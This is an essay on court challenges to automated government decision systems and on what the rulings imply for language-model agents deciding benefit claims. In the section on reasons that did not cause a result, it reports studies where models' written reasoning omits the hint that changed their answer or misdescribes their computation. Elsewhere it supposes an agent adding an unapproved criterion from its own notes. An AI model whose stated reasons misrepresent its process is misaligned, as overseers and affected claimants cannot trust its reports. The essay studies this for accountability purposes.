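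In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled on five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending, without deciding whether they were biased. The tools had been developed and tested mainly on non-Indigenous people, and Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, argued that they might not work properly for Indigenous prisoners. The results could affect his security level and chances of parole.

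Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. Seven of the nine judges held that the service had broken this duty, and the court issued a declaration saying so. The service had known of concerns about the tools since 2000 but kept using them without finding out whether they were valid for Indigenous prisoners.

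Ewert lost his constitutional claims, including the one for equal treatment, because he had not proved that the tools overestimated the risk for Indigenous people. Proving this would have required research that the prison service was best placed to do and had not done. The accuracy duty partly made up for this, because it let him win by showing that the service had failed to investigate. But the declaration he won did not forbid the service to use the tools, and it left open what should happen if research later showed no bias.

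A challenge to Britain's visa tool might have produced a clearer ruling. From 2015 the Home Office used software to sort visa applications into green, amber and red. It kept a secret list of nationalities it considered risky, and applicants with those nationalities were more likely to be rated red. Officials examined red applications more closely and refused them more often. The refusals could then count as evidence that the nationality was risky, which led to more red ratings.

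The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, brought a judicial review of a Home Office tool that used nationality as one of its criteria. They therefore did not have to infer discrimination from statistics. The dispute would probably have been about whether the discrimination was justified, since British equality law lets ministers authorise some differences in treatment by nationality in immigration matters. In August 2020, before the hearing, the Home Office stopped using the tool and promised to redesign the process. It did not admit that the tool was unlawful, and no court has decided whether ministers could authorise the use of a nationality list based partly on evidence that the list itself had helped produce.

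## Which legal arguments won and what they achieved

The Home Office withdrew its visa tool, but some other authorities lost in court and kept their systems, and others won and expanded theirs. The table compares eighteen disputes by the deciding argument and by what happened to the system afterwards.

| System | Year | Argument that decided the case | How it ended | Remedy | Did the system or a successor come back? |
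|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS scores in Wisconsin | 2016 | Due process (failed) | Judgment | Warnings in later sentencing reports | Never stopped |
| Idaho disability budgets | 2016 | Due process: secret booklet, unreliable tool | Judgment, then settlement | Promise of a new tool | Replacement still unfinished |
| Houston teacher scores | 2017 | Due process: teachers could not check scores | Settlement | No dismissals based on such scores | No sign of a return |
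| Arkansas home-care hours | 2018 | No public notice of the new rule | Judgment | Ban until the state adopted a rule properly | State later abandoned the algorithm |
| Canadian prison risk tools | 2018 | Statutory duty to use accurate information | Judgment | Declaration | Court did not forbid their use |
| Italian teacher postings | 2019 | Nobody could understand the rule | Judgment | Procedure held unlawful | Court still allows such software in principle |
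| Robodebt | 2019–2026 | No legal power (conceded) | Agreed orders, then two settlements | Refunds and compensation | No |
| SyRI | 2020 | Privacy: secrecy and weak safeguards | Judgment | Legislation lost its binding effect | Similar projects ran until 2023 |
| Facial recognition in South Wales | 2020 | Privacy: too much discretion; no proper check for bias | Judgment | Declaration | Yes |
| British visa tool | 2020 | None (claimants alleged discrimination) | Withdrawn before the hearing | None | Home Office promised a redesign |
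| Michigan's MiDAS | 2022 | Right to sue the state over due process | Judgment, then settlement | $20 million | Fraud findings by computer alone ended in 2015 |
| London gangs matrix | 2022 | Privacy (conceded) | Settlement | Removal of most people listed | New assessment system in 2024 |
| Police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg | 2023 | Informational self-determination | Judgment | Hamburg's law void, deadline for Hesse | Hesse kept its platform under a new law |
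| Pasco County's list | 2024 | Unlawful searches and other violations (admitted) | Settlement | $105,000 and a promise not to revive it | No |
| BOSCO | 2025 | Access to public information | Judgment | Order to hand over the source code | Never stopped |
| Humanities grants and ChatGPT | 2026 | No legal power, free speech, equal protection | Judgment, under appeal | Cancellations withdrawn | Court barred a repeat on similar grounds |
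| SAVE | 2026 | Breach of privacy statutes, unexplained change | Judgment, suspended | Expanded version set aside | In use during the appeal |
| Facial recognition in London | 2026 | Privacy (failed) | Judgment | None | Expanded |

Claimants won eight of these disputes, at least for a time, because officials exceeded the limits of a statute, skipped a required procedure or left people unable to contest a result. Privacy was the deciding issue in another four. A table of well-known cases cannot show how often each argument works in general, but it can be used to test explanations of why some arguments work better than others.

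### Why some arguments win more often

Proving that an authority acted without legal power is comparatively easy, as Deanna Amato's case showed, because the judge only has to compare what the authority did with what the statute allows.

But the argument works only if the court accepts the claimant's reading of the statute. Matthew Chaplin relied on the same Act as Amato and lost, and the ruling against SAVE may still be overturned because the US Supreme Court read the statutes differently from the trial judge.

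Complaints about notice and hearings have a similar advantage, because claimants can win by showing that nobody could check a result, without proving it was wrong. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach and warns that a purely technical debate tends to take place on terms set by the authority.

Eric Loomis made much the same complaint about COMPAS and lost, but the judge was free to disregard the score. Secrecy seems to violate due process mainly when the hidden number determines the result or nearly does.

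Privacy claims have done best against laws and policies that leave officials wide discretion, as in Hesse and South Wales. The Metropolitan Police won with a more precise policy.

SyRI fits this pattern less neatly, because its legislation failed in court despite containing many detailed rules. The rules did not help the government much because they hardly restrained it.

Judges seldom decide discrimination claims, and the humanities grants case is the main exception. Lawyers and scholars in Australia gave Fraser and Stardust several reasons why such claims are difficult. Awards are small, so people have little financial incentive to sue. Legislators wrote the law with bigoted people in mind, so it is hard to apply to a profile built from data that correlates with race or sex. One litigator found it easier to prove that a hospital had been negligent than that it had been racist. Huggins (2021)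 argued that the biases of opaque systems do not fit easily into the existing grounds of judicial review.

Errors matter more than the table suggests, because they can give claimants standing, as in the SAVE case, or strengthen a due process claim, as in Idaho. But claimants rarely win on accuracy alone, because few laws give them a right to an accurate system, though Canada's prison statute comes close. Judge Winmill did count the Idaho tool's unreliability against the state, but he saw far more evidence of its errors than most claimants can obtain.

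### Did a bill of rights make a difference?

Australia has no federal bill of rights, although Queensland, Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory have their own charters. Robodebt ended anyway, because the government had broken an ordinary statute. Australian lawyers are used to relying on other law in place of human rights. One told Fraser and Stardust that when the government tried to take phones from people in immigration detention, no human right was available, so he relied on the rule that the government may not take property without a proper statutory basis.

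A substitute of this kind works only until parliament provides the missing basis. *Regulating Automated Government Decision-Making* (Huggins, 2025) discusses a comparative book by the legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng, who points out that the Robodebt cases would not prevent automated welfare decisions that used an accurate method. Ng also finds that Australian law offers few ways to challenge flawed systems, whether through judicial review, discrimination law, data protection or freedom of information.

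The Dutch parliament had authorised SyRI by statute, so the claimants could not simply argue that the authorities lacked the power to use it and had to rely on Article 8. If Australia's Parliament had clearly authorised income averaging, as it later authorised apportionment, Amato would have had no comparable argument.

A bill of rights therefore matters most when the legislature has approved the system, but even then it does not guarantee that a challenge will succeed. In 2018, India's Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar, the national identity system, despite privacy concerns, a ruling Stewart lists as a defeat.

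It would also have added little to the next Australian scandal. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the federal government, reported on the employment department, which had unlawfully ended the benefits of 964 jobseekers. Since 2022 the law had required officials to exercise discretion before cancelling a benefit, but the department's software skipped that step. Some welfare advocates called it "Robodebt 2.0". The royal commission had recommended a general law on automation in government services, which might have led officials to find the mistake earlier. The government agreed in principle and opened a consultation in late 2024.

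### What makes a case winnable

Amato could point to a debt and a missing tax refund, which gave her a decision to challenge and standing to challenge it. A resident of a map square that PredPol marked for patrols had no such decision to challenge and no standing to sue. Pi and colleagues found that people tended to obtain some remedy when the harm was well documented and they could trace it to an identifiable institution. Where a system harms many people slightly, or without their knowledge, a case may depend on whether an organisation can sue on their behalf, as Dutch law allowed in the SyRI case.

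Claimants usually need the government's documents too, as the humanities grant recipients did. Stewart found that challengers with evidence nearly always succeeded, which supports this, but some of the coding is doubtful. The list of cases records full access to evidence for SyRI, although the Dutch government withheld the risk model even from the court. Stewart also describes three failed claims as cases in which the challengers had access, but the list records no access for any of them.

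The SyRI ruling suggests that government secrecy can help a claimant if the law requires the government to be transparent. Secrecy hurts claimants most when they have to prove an error.

Bringing these cases costs money, and most successful claimants had support from an organisation. According to Digital Freedom Fund's *Case analyses*, a public interest litigation project and a Dutch civil rights platform led the coalition against SyRI. In Stewart's data, people with a private lawyer or no lawyer lacked evidence in 9 of 32 resolved cases, compared with 4 of 55 for those supported by public interest groups, unions or academics.

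Australian litigators told Fraser and Stardust that they try to include claims for damages, because law firms and commercial funders need a return. The Robodebt class action, which claimed unjust enrichment and negligence, fits that approach. The need for a return disadvantages people whose loss is hard to value in money, such as those whose records the police have searched without their knowledge.

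### What the studies count

Researchers have only recently begun to study these lawsuits as a group. An article in Forced Migration Review, written for the May 2024 launch of a database of such cases, found little systematic analysis of who contests automated systems and on what grounds. Existing studies have counted quite different things.

Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, searched a US government repository for federal court opinions that mention artificial intelligence or machine learning. They found 727, discarded 168 in which AI was not central, and had GPT-5 classify most of the remaining 559 using categories they developed by hand. In 217 of the 559, AI was only a tool used in the lawsuit, such as a chatbot that wrote a document someone filed. Governments were defendants in 24 of the other 342 opinions, about 7%, and eight of those 24 concerned intellectual property.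 Only 22 opinions concerned discrimination, bias or civil rights.

These numbers probably understate the amount of litigation against governments. The search left out state courts, which decided *Loomis* and the Arkansas case, and it may have missed opinions that refer to a formula or a budget tool instead of AI. But the cases in the table are consistent with Yu and Hutson's main conclusion that outcomes depend less on where AI has caused harm than on which harms existing statutes recognise.

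Stewart's collection covers more countries and includes 30 disputes over government benefits and services. It counts 21 of the 23 resolved disputes as successes, but this is not a success rate for court rulings. The successes include the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which ended in a government's resignation, and the British visa tool, which no court ruled on.

Pi and colleagues collected 87 candidate cases from an incident database, earlier studies and the press. They chose 43 for variety, stopping when new cases no longer added to their categories, and did not try to measure a success rate. They traced each dispute over time and found that many victories were partial or reversible.

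In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) looked instead for systems that governments had paused or cancelled. They asked experts and searched public documents, and found 61 such systems in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Legal action contributed to 19 of these decisions, criticism or protest from civil society to 26, and official doubts about effectiveness to 31. The figures overlap because decisions often had several causes, but they suggest that governments give up systems more often because they doubt that the systems work than because someone sues. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) similarly treats abandonment as a decision by those in charge, usually after pressure from the people affected.

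### The cases that leave no precedent

Judgments are a biased sample of these disputes. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, which makes challenges look more successful. But governments often settle or withdraw when they expect to lose, which keeps some of the strongest claims out of the law reports. Terry Carney told Fraser and Stardust that powerful defendants may settle cases one by one to avoid a judgment that changes the law. He thought this was one reason effective litigation over Robodebt took so long.

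A government can also abandon an algorithm quickly if it has an alternative. In 2020 the British government dropped an algorithm for grading A-levels, the exams at the end of secondary school, and used teachers' assessments instead. Pi and colleagues attribute the speed partly to the availability of those assessments. Idaho had no comparable replacement for its budget tool.

Looking only at judgments probably distorts the picture of discrimination claims more than that of any other kind. The challenges to the visa tool and the gangs matrix were among the most promising discrimination cases in Britain, and both authorities backed down before a hearing. Private companies settle such claims too. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) lists 15 civil enforcement actions, including settled ones over recruitment software and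 insurance premiums. The shortage of judgments is therefore weak evidence that discrimination claims lack merit.

Most systems probably never face a lawsuit. The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, had 55 algorithmic tools on its register in 2025, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Public law litigation in the automated state*. British courts have examined very few of them.

### Do procedural wins matter?

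Critics say that governments learn from a procedural ruling only how to draft the same system properly. Vicki Sentas, a legal scholar, warned Fraser and Stardust that lawsuits can have "perverse effects" and entrench an injustice instead of ending it. Appelman and colleagues called the data-sharing bill that followed the SyRI judgment "arguably more invasive".

The critics' best evidence comes from police technology. Hesse kept its platform under a new law, South Wales Police resumed using facial recognition, and the Metropolitan Police expanded its own use of it.

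The welfare cases support them less. Australia has not legalised income averaging, and the Netherlands has not re-enacted SyRI. Dutch authorities continued similar neighbourhood projects, but they used other instruments instead of drafting a better SyRI law.

Re-enactment may also be harder than critics suggest, because a government must explain to parliament, in public, how a system works and whom it will affect. That may discourage it from proposing a crude system. Police powers may be easier to defend, because ministers can point to terrorism and serious crime.

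Defenders of these lawsuits can cite schemes that ended after a legal challenge. Fraser and Stardust credit the threat of liability with stopping Robodebt after tribunal decisions, news reports and official inquiries had failed. The timing supports them, since the policy changed soon after Amato's lawyers filed their arguments. According to Stewart, Poland abolished a system for profiling unemployed people in 2019, after the country's constitutional court had ruled against the system.

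The repayments are also substantial. Huggins puts the total redress for Robodebt, including cancelled debts, at more than A$2.4 billion. Arkansas gave people back pay, although Pi and colleagues note that it resisted an audit of the algorithm. But rulings do not always lead to payments, as the BOSCO case shows.

It is harder to judge whether lawsuits produce narrower laws. The Metropolitan Police's policy is narrower than those that failed in South Wales, but it is still disputed whether Germany's new police laws are narrow enough.

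Idaho's case fits neither account, because the state has not re-enacted its old system or delivered the replacement it promised. Pi and colleagues advise claimants to treat enforcement as a separate stage that needs its own planning and pressure. The problem was familiar by the time Richardson, Schultz and Southerland (2019) titled a workshop session "You won! Now what?" in *Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report*.

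## What the rulings mean for more capable AI in government

Most of the systems that courts have ruled on applied written rules or added up points. Governments can now give the same work to language models, including agents, which search files and operate other software to carry out a task in many steps. Few judgments concern such systems, but earlier rulings set four requirements that could apply to them. Someone with legal authority must make the decision, and the people affected must be able to learn the reasons. The government body must also settle its criteria in advance and keep records that a court can check.

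### Who made the decision?

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to waive the interest. In December 2014 an officer typed some figures into a template for bulk letters and sent the result without reading it. According to the letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, interest included. Pintarich borrowed money and paid. The office later called the letter a mistake and refused to waive more than a small part of the interest.

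In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three judges on the Federal Court of Australia thought Pintarich had read the tax office's letter in the natural way, but they still ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive interest requires both reaching a conclusion through a mental process and expressing it outwardly. The officer had never made up his mind about the interest, so there was no decision that Pintarich could hold the office to.

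Justice Kerr dissented. He thought this idea of a decision might soon be "an artefact of the past", because software already decided many cases without human thought. He would have asked whether the outside world would understand the letter as a decision. Otherwise, he warned, officials could disown what they had sent by pointing to what they had really been thinking. The High Court refused to hear an appeal that October, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

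The majority's test could help either side in a dispute about an AI agent. An authority could refuse to make a payment the agent had promised, and a claimant could argue that a debt notice was not a valid decision because no person had considered it. Parliament can settle the question by statute. Australia's law on business names, for example, already lets a computer program make decisions that count as the agency's own.

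The Federal Court of Canada attached much less importance to the software in *Haghshenas v Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023). An officer at the embassy in Ankara had refused a work permit to Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian citizen who wanted to start a lift and escalator business. Haghshenas objected that a program called Chinook had helped produce the refusal. Justice Henry Brown accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled material for the decision, but considered this irrelevant because a visa officer had made the decision and the court had to review only whether the procedure was fair and the result reasonable.

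*Haghshenas* only weakly supports letting officials sign whatever a language model recommends. Canada's immigration department states in *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) that Chinook is an Excel-based tool that displays case information and uses no AI. According to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, Chinook does not recommend decisions. Brown also applied a low standard of fairness because foreigners have no unqualified right to enter Canada. Someone who already receives a benefit could probably demand a higher standard.

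In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the EU's Court of Justice looked at how much influence the software had. A woman had been refused a loan because of a poor credit score. SCHUFA refused to tell her how it weighed the factors in the score, and said that its business partners made the decisions. But banks refused the loan in almost all cases when a score was too low.

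The court held that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have to explain the refusal properly, because the agency could say it had not decided anything and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. EU law prohibits such automated decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them and contains suitable safeguards. A benefits office would usually need such a law.

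Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office approves 98 of every 100 refusals that a language model recommends, usually within a minute. Under the reasoning in *Haghshenas*, she made the decisions. Under *Pintarich*, it would matter whether she reached her own conclusion in each case. Under *SCHUFA*, the recommendation is probably the decision, because the EU court relied on the broad meaning of "decision" and on the score's determining role. The court was also worried about a gap in legal protection, but the office could fairly argue that this gap does not exist here because it runs the model itself and can explain the result.

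### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Many laws rely on a human reviewer to correct mistakes made by software. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 such policy documents. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed that staff could overrule the software, and 7 required human involvement to be "meaningful".

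Green argues that an authority can avoid the restrictions on purely automated decisions by having a person rubber-stamp them. Giving staff real discretion may not help, because people often reject good advice and accept bad advice. In one study he cites, London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often overruled risk tools, but typically to detain people whom the tools had recommended for release. Green mentions one exception, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of a risk tool's errors.

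Newer research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, is more mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did realistic work. Several of the studies that found it used paid online participants, who judged matters they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. In an experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US military academy at West Point.

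The most relevant experiment concerns default judgments, which courts grant when a defendant does not respond. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in each debt case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the debt collector and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused judgment altogether.

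They then built an assistant that uses language models to check each requirement and quotes the passages it relies on. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement than those who worked alone, and 25.9% faster. The students had more time than court staff do. Average accuracy can also rise even if wrong recommendations misled some people who would otherwise have been right.

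These results suggest that Green was too pessimistic about human review in general, but they support his objection to laws that assume it works. A careful reviewer with good evidence can improve on a poor manual process. A busy benefits office has to measure whether it gets the same result. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial tasks.

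*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examined Avola, a tool that supports decisions on benefits. Caseworkers officially make the final decision, but they may trust the tool too much because they think it simply applies the law.

Agents make review harder because they can make a mistake long before they produce an answer. If an agent opens the wrong person's wage record in its third step, the letter it writes in its twentieth may still match that record. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch such errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise agents while they work.

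Accuracy alone does not show how much human checking a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of cases with one system and 29.6% with the other, possibly because some systems are better at indicating which of their answers are doubtful. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight also depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers.

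### Reasons that did not cause the result

A language model can write a fluent justification for almost any decision, but it may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

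Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal computations, has found similar gaps. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how an Anthropic model added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers' tracing method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Both studies used models that are now old, but researchers still cannot give a court a complete account of why a large model produced a particular answer.

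How serious this is depends on the complaint. Judges cannot directly observe how a human official reasoned either. In *Haghshenas*, Brown cited the Canadian test that the reasoning must "add up" and fit the facts and the law. If a model writes that a claimant earns more than the limit, and her payslips confirm it, the refusal is probably justified however the model arrived at it.

The real cause of a decision matters more in a discrimination case. Suppose a model finds a mistake in a claim from a woman with a foreign surname but overlooks the same mistake in other people's claims. The model's stated reason is true, but it has treated her worse. An authority can test for this by running the same files with different names. Worledge and colleagues ran this test on their assistant and found no meaningful differences in accuracy by race or gender.

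How the model reached its result also matters under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, so a justification the model wrote afterwards would not be enough without evidence that it described the actual process.

Authorities can partly avoid the problem by designing systems whose results are easy to verify. The assistant for default judgments finds relevant quotations, checks them, and then writes its recommendation. A user can compare the recommendation with the court file without trusting the model's explanation of its reasoning. According to earlier research cited by Worledge and colleagues, free-form explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, while evidence they can check may have the opposite effect.

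### Do the criteria have to stay fixed?

An EU directive requires airlines to hand over passengers' booking data. A unit in each country compares the data with "pre-determined" criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each one, without human intervention or review. The judges feared that nobody might be able to understand why such a system had flagged a passenger, which would make the match difficult to review or challenge in court.

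The passenger-data ruling also contains versions of the other three demands. Staff must check every match individually, using clear and objective criteria, and document both the automated processing and their own review. People must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and the programs work to decide whether to go to court. They do not necessarily get to see the criteria at that stage, but a court reviewing a decision must be able to examine them.

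France's Constitutional Council had already dealt with self-learning systems in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018. It upheld a law that lets authorities make individual decisions by algorithm alone, subject to several conditions:

- The authority must disclose that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain its main characteristics. If secrecy prevents this explanation, the algorithm cannot be the sole basis for a decision.
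- The person must be able to appeal to the authority, which may not rely on the algorithm alone when it reconsiders the case.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

The Council added that the authority must control the algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain in detail how the algorithm processed the person's case. An authority therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

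Neither ruling bars every modern model. In both cases, the court objected to software that changes its criteria without human approval. A language model normally does not learn from the cases it handles, because its developer sets the weights during training and they stay the same until the next version. An authority that tests and approves one version could argue that it has settled the criteria in advance.

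This argument is stronger for some uses than for others. If a model only extracts the dates from a booking and ordinary software applies the written criteria, officials still know what the criteria are. If the model itself judges which passengers look suspicious, the criteria are encoded somewhere in billions of weights. Even if those weights never change, the EU judges' concern about opacity would still apply, and the French requirement of a detailed, intelligible explanation would be just as hard to meet.

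An agent's criteria can also change when the supplier replaces the model with a newer version. Even if the model's weights stay the same, an official may edit the instructions, and some agents consult notes they kept on earlier cases. If an agent records that employees of a certain firm usually understate their hours, and then checks their claims more strictly, it has added a criterion that no official approved. This comes close to what both courts prohibited.

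The two rulings are also narrow. The Court of Justice was interpreting one directive, and the French conditions apply only to decisions based solely on an algorithm. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court later allowed police to use self-learning systems in some circumstances, provided the law contained special safeguards.

### What a court would need to see

For a program with fixed rules, a court may be able to reconstruct a decision from the code and the person's data. To reconstruct an agent's decision, it would need at least:

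- the exact version of the model and its settings;
- the full instructions, including policy documents and notes from earlier cases;
- the person's documents as they stood at the time;
- every search and action, in order, with the information that each one returned;
- the result, the name of the reviewer, and what the reviewer saw and changed;
- tests of that version, including error rates for different groups.

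In the humanities grants case, the prompt and the answers to it were valuable evidence, but with agents the steps between the prompt and the answer matter too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls it "observability debt" when people cannot diagnose an error because the records of what depended on what are missing. *Beyond accuracy* recommends recording who has to justify an assessment of a system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action.

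Because a language model's answers can vary, rerunning a claim once would prove little. If an expert reruns a refused claim 100 times and gets 60 refusals and 40 approvals, the outcome depended partly on chance, which is hard to defend if the law entitles everyone who meets the conditions to the benefit. If the model refuses the original claim every time but approves it whenever the expert corrects one date, that date probably decided the case.

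Such tests require the old version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn. An authority would therefore need a contract that guarantees access to that version for as long as people can challenge its decisions. This can take years, as Deanna Amato learned of her Robodebt debt more than six years after the period it covered.

### Can existing law cope?

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that US agencies can use machine learning without breaking established legal principles. In their view, people still choose the goal, and the model is like a measuring instrument that helps them reach it. Courts deciding due process claims already weigh the risk of error against the burden of better procedures, so an accurate model could satisfy due process. Officials could justify a model by explaining its purpose, its data and how they tested it, without tracing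 every calculation.

In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron argue that an agency weakens the case for its broad powers when it hands its judgment to software it does not understand. Legislators give agencies those powers because agencies have expertise and can respond flexibly to individual cases. Calo and Citron still accept some automation, but they want agencies to choose tools that add to their abilities.

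The rulings support part of each view. Judges dealt with the Idaho budget tool using constitutional principles much older than the software, as Coglianese and Lehr would expect. But Coglianese and Lehr's comparison of algorithms to measuring instruments fits a general-purpose language model less well than a model trained for one task. Officials have to define what a specialised model should predict in order to build it, but they can use a language model without defining the most important term, as happened with "DEI" in the grants case. That case also illustrates Calo and Citron's concern, because the officials who cancelled the grants bypassed the NEH's experts.

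Others want more control before an authority starts using a system. Green would require agencies to justify the algorithm and show that evidence supports their plans for human oversight. The public could then review and approve the proposal. This process could have exposed Robodebt's income averaging before the first letter went out. Prior approval is less reliable for AI agents because nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance, so an authority would also have to monitor them in use.

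### The rules that governments have adopted

The EU's AI Act takes this preventive approach. It classifies AI systems that authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, along with many systems for policing, migration and the courts. A public body that uses such a system must:

- assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use;
- register the use in an EU database;
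- appoint overseers with the necessary training and authority;
- keep the system's logs for at least six months;
- inform the people affected and, on request, explain the system's role in a decision.

A 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Providers and users of older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Some prohibitions have applied since February 2025, including a ban on using only a person's profile or personality to predict that they will commit a crime. The minimum period for keeping logs is much too short for disputes like Amato's, though other laws may require authorities to keep them longer.

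Britain relaxed its rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which generally lets organisations make significant decisions by software alone if they do not use sensitive data. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and have a human intervene. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so having someone approve the software's decision without properly reviewing it does not avoid these duties. Central government departments must also publish records of certain algorithmic tools.

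From 10 December 2026, a change to Australia's Privacy Act will require federal agencies and many businesses to say in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they make by computer, or with substantial help from one. This should make the systems easier to discover, but it does not give anyone an explanation of their own case.

The US government's main rules on federal agencies' use of AI are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. If AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights, the agency must test the system beforehand, assess its impact, monitor it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies can waive these requirements, and the memorandum gives individuals no rights they can enforce in court. It does not bind the states, which run many benefit programmes.

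### An agent that reviews benefit claims

American states will soon have a strong incentive to automate checks on food benefits. From October 2027, a state must pay part of their cost if its payment errors, including underpayments, reach 6% of the total. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates a system where a language model reads each file before payment and flags possible discrepancies for staff to check. In the simulation, choosing cases by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining risk scores with AI flags.

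The result depends on assumptions about how well the system and its reviewers would perform, not on measurements. In the simulation, the model flags 80% of the errors visible in the documents, and 80% of its flags are correct. Staff spend five minutes on each flag and correct 80% of the real errors they see. The model cannot find income from a job the applicant never disclosed.

Suppose 10,000 claims contain 1,000 visible errors. At these rates, the model flags 800 of them and raises 200 false flags. Staff spend about 83 hours checking all 1,000 flags, and they correct 640 errors. The other 360 remain, as they would have without the system. If staff also wrongly accept one in ten of the false flags, they create 20 new errors.

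Suppose the state uses an agent that also calculates the new benefit and drafts the notice. A woman submits a payslip for $800 that covers two weeks. The agent reads it as weekly pay, calculates her income as twice what it is, and drafts a notice reducing her benefit.

A caseworker who sees only the draft letter will probably approve it. In Europe, a court could then apply the reasoning in SCHUFA and treat the draft as the decision. She has a real chance to catch a mistake if the payslip appears next to the calculation and she has the time and authority to reject the draft. The office can check whether this works by occasionally inserting drafts with known errors and counting how many the staff find.

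The letter must also give the woman enough detail to notice the error, such as "we counted $800 a week from your payslip of 3 May" rather than "your income is too high". She doesn't need to know how the model processed the image. An American court would also expect proper notice and an opportunity for a hearing before the state cuts her benefit.

To keep the criteria fixed, the office could use the agent to extract figures from documents and ordinary software to calculate the benefit under the rules. It could also prevent the agent from carrying notes from one claim to the next, and test each new version of the agent on old claims with known answers. Those tests should include claims with two-week payslips.

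If the mistake still gets through, the log should show that the agent recorded the wrong pay period and that the caseworker approved the draft in, say, 20 seconds. The office could then search for every other two-week payslip that the same version of the agent read as weekly pay, and correct those claims before anyone else has to appeal.
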